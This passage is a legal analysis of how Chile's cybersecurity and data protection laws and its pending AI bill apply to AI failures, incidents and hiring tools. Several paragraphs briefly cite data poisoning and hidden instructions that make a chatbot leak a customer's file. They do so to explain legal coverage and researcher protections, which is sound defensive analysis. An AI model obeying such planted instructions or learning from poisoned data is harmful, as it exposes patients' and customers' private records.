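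Where a sector regulator has issued cybersecurity rules at least equivalent in effect to these duties, that regulator, rather than ANCI, inspects and sanctions under its own law.

### When is an AI failure an incident?

An incident is any event, with or without an attacker, that compromises the confidentiality or integrity of information, the availability or resilience of systems, or the authentication of processes. It must be reported if it has a significant effect. Under article 27, an incident has a significant effect if it can interrupt an essential service or harm people's health, or if it affects systems that contain personal data. Its importance depends partly on the number of people affected, its duration and its geographic extent.

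The cybersecurity law applies well to some flaws peculiar to AI and badly to others. If an intruder enters a hospital's archive and changes the labels on scans used to retrain its model, this unauthorised change to stored information is a loss of integrity. It is reportable because the retrained model could harm patients. The law also covers hidden instructions in a document that make a chatbot reveal a customer's file, since they expose information.

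Poisoned web pages are a less clear case of a cybersecurity incident. An attacker can publish misleading pages and wait for a developer's crawler to collect them, without touching the developer's systems. ANCI could argue that the attacker altered the model, which is an information asset, but the developer made the change by training on the pages. A diagnostic model that misses tumours because its original training data were poor is dangerous, but it is not a cybersecurity incident, because nothing leaked, nobody altered anything and the system stayed available.

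### A leak of patient records

A private hospital that ANCI has designated sends scans and patient records to an AI supplier. The supplier manages the diagnostic service on its own servers, and ANCI has not designated it. At 9:00 on a Monday, the supplier finds that someone has copied 40,000 records. It tells the hospital at 15:00.

The supplier and the hospital both have to report to ANCI's national incident response team. The supplier reports as a provider of managed IT services, and the hospital as a health care provider whose patients' data have leaked. Under Article 9, each institution must send an early alert within three hours of learning of the incident, so the hospital's deadline is six hours after the supplier's.

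| Who tells whom | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier sends ANCI an early alert | Monday, 12:00 | Yes |
| Hospital sends ANCI an early alert | Monday, 18:00 | Yes |
| Both send ANCI an update | Thursday, 72 hours after learning of it | Yes |
| Hospital sends ANCI its action plan | The following Monday, after seven days | Yes |
| Both send ANCI a final report | 15 days after their early alerts | Yes |
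| Hospital warns patients | If ANCI requires it | Yes |
| Supplier tells the hospital | No fixed number of hours | From 15 October 2027 |
| Hospital tells the Data Protection Agency | Without undue delay | From 15 October 2027 |
| Hospital tells each patient | No fixed number of hours | From 15 October 2027 |

If the leak disrupts care, for example because the hospital has to disconnect the model and scans pile up, the hospital's update is due within 24 hours instead of the ordinary 72, on Tuesday at 15:00. The article does not specify when the 72 hours begin, so counting from discovery is the cautious choice. If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the hospital files a progress report instead. None of the reports may include personal data.

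Incident reporting is currently weakest between supplier and hospital. The cybersecurity law requires heads of public services to demand incident information from their IT suppliers and forbids contract clauses that obstruct it, but it has no such rule for private hospitals. Until October 2027, this hospital needs a contract clause that requires its supplier to report incidents. Without one, the supplier may not tell the hospital about the leak.

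From then on, article 14 sexies of the data law will require the hospital, as the controller, to report the leak to the Data Protection Agency by the fastest means possible if there is a reasonable risk to people's rights. The article doesn't set a number of hours, unlike the GDPR, which sets 72. Because health data are sensitive, the hospital must also tell the patients, in plain language, which data leaked, what the consequences could be and what it has done about the leak. If it cannot reach them individually, it must publish a notice in national mass media. For now, patients have a right to be told about the leak only if ANCI orders the hospital to tell them.

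Two regulators will then be handling the same leak. The cybersecurity law directs ANCI to try to set up a single window for notifying several authorities at once, and it bars two administrative fines for the same facts on the same legal grounds. But a hospital that notifies neither ANCI nor its patients has probably breached two separate duties and could be fined for each.

### Security by design and people who look for flaws

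Article 3 lists security and privacy by design among the law's principles. Those who design, implement and manage computer systems must take into account "the security and privacy of the personal data they process". The phrase "of the personal data" can be read as limiting both "security" and "privacy", in which case the principle would not cover tampering with a model trained on anonymised scans. On either reading, the principle carries no specific fine and has little effect on a developer that provides no essential service.

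Article 11 gives ANCI a more promising tool, since it lets the agency set standards for anyone who supplies goods or services to the state, and security rules for developing the software that public bodies use. Without a new statute, ANCI could require a ministry's AI supplier to check where its training data came from and to test the model against hidden instructions.

The law also protects some researchers who break into systems to find flaws. Article 55 amends the computer crime law (21.459) so that they face no criminal penalty for the access itself if they registered with ANCI, told the agency beforehand, and immediately reported what they found to ANCI and the system's owner. They may not go further than they need to prove the flaw or make the flaw public. The protection covers state administration systems. For any other system, the researcher needs the owner's consent.

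The prohibited methods, which include altering and extracting data, are the main difficulty for research on AI flaws. A researcher would most directly show that a model can be poisoned by altering its training data, or that it has memorised patient records by making it output some. The researcher could test poisoning on a separate copy if the public body supplies one. Typing awkward questions into a ministry's public chatbot is probably not a crime in the first place, because the offence involves getting past a technical barrier. The ban on publicity has no time limit, so a researcher may lose the protection by publishing a paper about a flaw, even after the ministry has fixed it.

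In October 2026 ANCI (2026) announced a public reporting site that, it says, accepts anonymous reports of vulnerabilities. Article 19 obliges the agency to keep secret the names of people who report vulnerabilities and frees its staff from the usual duty to report crimes. This makes prosecution less likely, but a researcher who has not met the conditions of article 55 can still be prosecuted if the system's owner finds out some other way.

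### What the incident reports show

Besides designating operators and drafting standards, ANCI has spent its first two years collecting incident reports and training people. Its first national exercise, on 29 October 2026, drew 636 participants, according to ANCI's *Más de 600 personas de todo Chile compitieron en el primer Ejercicio*.

Organizations filed 566 reports of significant incidents under the cybersecurity law between January and 15 October 2026, compared with 213 in 2025, when the reporting duty applied for only ten months. Roa Núñez puts the monthly average at about 21 in 2025 and 60 in 2026. Reports from the three technology categories where most AI suppliers would belong (digital services, digital infrastructure and managed IT) rose from about 25 to about 140, and those from health providers rose from about 20 to almost 50.

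Much of the increase is probably due to better reporting. People familiar with the figures told Roa Núñez that more institutions had begun to comply, and that there was no evidence that AI-enabled attacks were behind the increase. Cristóbal Luksic, a technology lawyer, agreed that familiarity with the law played a part but thought that AI had also made attacks faster and easier. Both may have contributed, but the number of reports alone isn't enough to determine how much each did.

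David Leal, who heads the digital skills organisation Innovacien, questioned why states should spend public money defending against attacks that private laboratories' models make possible. The cybersecurity law puts the burden on the institution under attack. The developer of a model used by an attacker has no obligations to ANCI unless it provides an essential service itself. The published incident figures do not show how often AI was involved in attacks or defence, because they are sorted by the victim's sector, and article 33 makes the underlying records secret.

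## The AI bill and what it would take from both laws

The data law imposes duties on whoever controls personal data, and the cybersecurity law on whoever runs an essential service. A company that builds an AI model and sells it to others can fall outside both. The AI bill would regulate that company directly, and the version the Chamber of Deputies passed relies on the data regulator to do it. On 4 December 2026, President Kast's government proposed replacing that version with one that leaves all penalties to other laws.

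### From licences to levels of risk

Eight deputies, from Christian Democrats to Communists, filed the original motion on 24 April 2023, according to *Inteligencia Artificial* (Pulso Legislativo FADMED, 2024). Its text, *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024), proposed a National AI Commission to evaluate and authorise AI systems. On 7 May 2024, President Gabriel Boric's government introduced its own bill, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), and the Chamber merged the two.

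The government's bill used four levels of risk taken from the EU's AI Act, with no licensing system. A technical council would define which uses fell into each level, and the future Data Protection Agency would impose the sanctions, as Radio Nuevo Mundo reported at the launch in *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024). Deputies then cut the text from 32 permanent articles to 18 and removed the council, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a critical study from the Universidad Católica (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025). By December 2025 the bill was in the Senate.

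Article 6 of the Chamber's text classifies the uses of AI systems:

- **Unacceptable risk:** uses incompatible with fundamental rights. Nobody may distribute, market or put into service a system intended for them.
- **High risk:** uses that could significantly affect fundamental rights, especially if the system fails or someone misuses it.
- **Limited risk:** uses where people who deal with the system face a minor risk of manipulation, deception or error.
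- **No evident risk:** everything else.

The bill would ban uses including social scoring, harmful manipulation of behaviour, and real-time remote biometric recognition in public spaces, with narrow exceptions, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026). Stricter duties would apply to systems used in education, employment, health and public order. Fines would reach 20,000 UTM (about 1.43 million dollars), the same as the data law's basic maximum for a very serious breach.

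The ban on live face recognition would add little for private companies, because the data law will already require express consent from each person whose face the software measures, which a shopping centre could not get from a crowd. The ban would matter more for the police, who have looser rules on sensitive data, so its value depends on how wide the exceptions are. The ban on social scoring would add more, because the data law restricts the practice only indirectly, through its rules on legal bases and automated decisions.

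### Where the bill leans on the two laws

The Data Protection Agency seems to have kept its role in the Chamber's text. Amunátegui and colleagues repeat objections from the 2024 hearings to the agency's broad new powers and to the technical council. They note that deputies later removed the council, but do not say the same of the agency's powers. The Senate's summary, as CNN Chile relays it, mentions an institution that would supervise compliance, audit high-risk systems and impose fines, but does not name it. The text in the Senate's file would show whether the agency kept its role.

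The bill's principles also overlap with both laws. *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a June 2025 presentation, lists "privacy and data governance" and "technical security" among them. Amunátegui and colleagues consider much of this redundant. They think training data should be judged by whether the developer obtained and used them lawfully, which the data law and the anti-discrimination law (20.609) already cover. They would replace talk of ethical alignment with a legal audit of the dataset.

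They are right about privacy, where a second set of principles can only create confusion. But lawful data can still produce a bad tool. If a company trains a hiring model on ten years of its own decisions, and its managers mostly hired men, the company may have a valid legal basis for using every CV and the model may still rank women lower. The anti-discrimination law lets a rejected woman sue afterwards, if she finds out. A company required to examine the data before using the tool would catch the problem earlier.

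The study also criticises the bill for neither banning nor mentioning manipulation of the data used to build AI systems, an omission it finds surprising. It is already hard to use the cybersecurity law against an attacker who plants misleading web pages for a crawler to collect, and the AI bill would not change that.

Incidents are where the bill would add most to the cybersecurity law. Article 3 of the Chamber's text defines an incident as the use of an AI system that leads to any of these results:

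- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious disruption of a public utility or critical infrastructure;
- a violation of fundamental rights;
- damage to people, property or the environment;
- an infringement of copyright.

This definition depends on the harm caused, whereas the cybersecurity law's depends on whether something has compromised information or systems. If a badly trained diagnostic model missed tumours and a patient was seriously harmed, that would be an AI incident under the bill, but the cybersecurity law would not cover it. The theft of the same model's weights is an incident for ANCI but probably not under the bill. A chatbot that reveals a customer's file would count under both, because the protection of personal data is a constitutional right.

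The definition of an incident is too broad because it includes minor harms. A chatbot reproducing song lyrics would count as an incident, just as a fatal misdiagnosis would. It is also unclear what a company would have to do after an incident. Experts consulted in 2024 found the proposed procedure for serious incidents inadequate, and the study's outline of the Chamber's text lists no separate part on incidents.

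Published accounts of the bill describe no enforcement role for ANCI. ANCI would still supervise the security of essential services' AI systems under Law 21.663. A hospital could therefore have to explain the same failure to ANCI and to the AI regulator, and the bill would need a rule on how the two share information.

### A hiring tool under both texts

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a tool that ranks 3,000 applicants for 60 jobs, using their CVs and recorded interviews. From October 2027 the chain, as controller, must comply with the data law. Because the tool is used for hiring, it would also fall under the bill's stricter duties. The table takes those duties from the government's 2024 bill, which spelled them out in most detail, but the final wording could differ.

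| Matter | The data law requires | The bill would add | Could both punish the same conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' data | A legal basis, and normally express consent for sensitive data | Checks on the data used to train and test the tool | Yes, if the tool learned from health records without consent |
| Risks | An impact assessment before large-scale or other high-risk processing | Risk management for as long as the tool is in use | Yes, if nobody studied the risks |
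| Rejected applicants | An explanation, human intervention and a review | A design that lets a person supervise and correct the tool | Yes, if staff cannot change the ranking |
| Records | Proof that the processing was lawful | Technical documents and logs of how the tool operated | Seldom |
| Performance | Accurate and up-to-date personal data | An accurate and secure tool | Yes, if weak security exposes the CVs |

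The bill's largest addition is to make more companies responsible for the tool. Under the data law, a supplier that sells software but never handles the applicants' data has almost no duties to them. The bill covers providers, importers and distributors as well as the organisations that use a system. The chain cannot correct a model it did not build, so it makes sense to put some duties on the company that built it. According to the Senate's summary, however, the bill applies to foreign companies only if they are domiciled in Chile. It would therefore cover a local distributor but not a California supplier with no Chilean domicile.

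The bill is also unclear about tools that grade applicants' facial expressions. It defines emotion-recognition systems but, as Amunátegui and colleagues point out, does not mention them again.

The chain risks being punished twice for the same conduct. If it knowingly trained the tool on applicants' medical records without their consent, that would be a very serious breach of the data law, and it could also breach the bill's duty to check training data. The maximum fines under both would total 40,000 UTM, or 2.85 million dollars. Chilean courts generally do not allow two sanctions when the person, the facts and the legal ground are all the same. The chain would argue that both rules protect applicants' privacy. The regulator would answer that the data law punishes the misuse of the records and the bill punishes the use of an unsafe tool. That answer is plausible, so the bill should specify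 which law prevails, as the cybersecurity law partly does for its own fines. The problem is smaller if the Data Protection Agency enforces both, because it can bring one case, whereas two separate regulators would have no reason to forgo a fine.

### Are the two laws a foundation?

Many people in the Chilean debate would put the two laws first. Amunátegui and colleagues cite a 2024 work by Álvarez and Mena that recommends implementing the data law and consolidating the cybersecurity rules before regulating AI. The argument behind this position has three premises:

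1. Much of the harm from AI passes through personal data or insecure systems.
2. The two laws already impose duties at those points.
3. The agencies that enforce these duties can enforce AI rules too.

The bill's list of incidents is a fair test of whether AI harms involve personal data or insecure systems. Violations of fundamental rights often do, as when a model is used to refuse a loan or rank a family for a subsidy. Disruption of a utility usually does too, because a system outage counts as a cybersecurity incident. Physical injury, damage to property or the environment, and copyright infringement often do not. A delivery robot that hits a pedestrian, or a chatbot that gives an anonymous user the wrong dosage for a medicine, may have processed no personal data and suffered no intrusion.

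Defenders of the argument can reply that other laws deal with those cases. Courts award compensation for injuries, the consumer service SERNAC has issued a circular on how consumer law applies to AI, and the financial regulator has consulted on technical rules for algorithmic trading and investment advice. This reply is good for a single serious injury but weaker for small harms to each of a million people, because nobody has enough at stake to sue. Amunátegui and colleagues describe this problem themselves, and point to collective consumer actions as Chile's nearest thing to a remedy.

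The two laws often impose duties on someone other than the person who could prevent the harm. The hospital is responsible for the diagnostic model and the bank for the score, while the developer may not be accountable to anyone. A buyer large enough to negotiate a contract can pass some of the burden back to the developer, but a clinic that rents a model from a foreign laboratory on standard terms cannot. The data law also does not clearly apply its article on automated decisions to public bodies, and none of its new duties take effect before October 2027.

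Enforcement is the weakest part of the argument at present. The Data Protection Agency has five nominees but no council. Once it opens, it would have to audit AI systems on top of its work under the data law, and critics of the 2024 bill objected that the bill gave the agency these powers without clearly increasing its budget. The experts consulted that year also doubted that the state had the trained staff to supervise complex systems. They expected some companies that could not afford to comply to hide their use of AI.

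Even so, a separate AI regulator would face the same shortage of specialists and would take years to set up. The data agency must learn to examine automated decisions anyway, because people will bring it complaints about them. ANCI's record of designating operators is encouraging, although ANCI, unlike the data agency, did not need a council to begin work. It would be sensible to give the data agency its AI powers in stages, with funding, starting with automated decisions about people.

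### The government's replacement

Kast's government wants a different kind of law. At the end of August 2026, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that the government would submit a full substitute amendment within days. Science minister Ximena Lincolao called the inherited bill "incongruous" and looked to the United States and Singapore, where T13 reported that the approach encourages investment and innovation. In October she was preparing a more flexible text without risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). She argued that a country that merely observes the technology is a passenger, and rejected the idea that a country must choose between innovation and safety.

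The finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress then raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to the draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One objection was the cost to the treasury of a proposal to give technology firms 100% accelerated depreciation, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable income at once instead of over several years.

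In early November the Senate's science committee stopped waiting and unanimously approved the existing bill in general, with a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments. The vote cleared the bill for the full Senate, but press reports up to 7 December mention no vote there.

The government filed its amendment on the day of the deadline. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes a framework law that allows AI to be developed and used without prior authorisation, focuses on the state, and leaves sanctions to sectoral and general laws. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works are left for later debate. Lincolao said the text enshrines the freedom to innovate.

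This design would divide enforcement among several regulators instead of giving it to one. If the supermarket chain's tool treated applicants unlawfully, the Data Protection Agency would act under the data law and the labour authorities under labour law. ANCI would keep its role in essential services, and SERNAC would handle consumer matters. Because the AI law would have no penalties of its own, the chain would no longer risk a separate fine under it, but enforcement would depend more on the two 2024 laws than it would under the Chamber's text.

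### The case for the change and the case against it

The 2023 motion required prior authorisation, but the science ministry maintained in 2025, under Boric, that the later bill did not. The absence of prior authorisation is therefore a smaller change than it sounds. The main dispute is over risk categories and penalties.

Amunátegui and colleagues wrote before Kast took office, but they give the fullest argument for the government's position. They compare a general AI law to a "framework law on electricity". They argue that a chatbot raises questions of consumer law when it answers customers and of medical liability when it assists in surgery, and that the specialised regulators know those fields best. They also argue that classifying risks in advance burdens small developers with uncertainty before they have sold anything, and that Chile has a small industry and fewer resources than Europe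 to run such a system.

The comparison with electricity is a weaker objection than it looks, because the Chamber's text classifies uses of AI and would put a customer-service chatbot and a surgical one at different levels. The stronger objection is that a list of uses goes out of date quickly and fits general-purpose models badly. The paper proposes replacing the categories with common technical standards for building AI. A developer certified as compliant would be legally presumed to have taken due care, and courts would settle claims for damage. This plan is therefore more demanding than a law that mainly promotes AI, and it would still need people who can judge whether a certificate is reliable.

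The experts in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) warn that the challenge is to reduce bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. The timing makes this warning more serious, because if Congress passed the government's text in early 2027, sanctions for the misuse of personal data would depend on a law that was not yet in force. Another concern is that if the bans are removed along with the risk categories, a private social-scoring scheme would be lawful whenever it complied with the data law.

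Singapore is an awkward model for Chile for the same reason. It has no general AI law and relies partly on financial regulation and data protection, but its data regulator has been operating since 2013, while Chile's has not yet opened.

The amendment's focus on the state could be its most useful part, because the data law's protection against automated decisions is least certain when public bodies make them. A rule that gave every family an explanation and a human review when an algorithm refuses it a subsidy would close that gap. Amunátegui and colleagues would go further and require public bodies to register the systems they use and have each one audited before it allocates any resources, with the report open to anyone affected. But principles for the responsible use of AI in government would add little to the guidelines ministries already have.

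*Ley de IA en Chile* (Gandolfi, 2026) argues that the question is which model of governance would both protect people and build Chile's own AI capacity. Congress is still some way from deciding. If the Senate adopts the government's text, the bill goes back to the Chamber, which passed the risk-based version.
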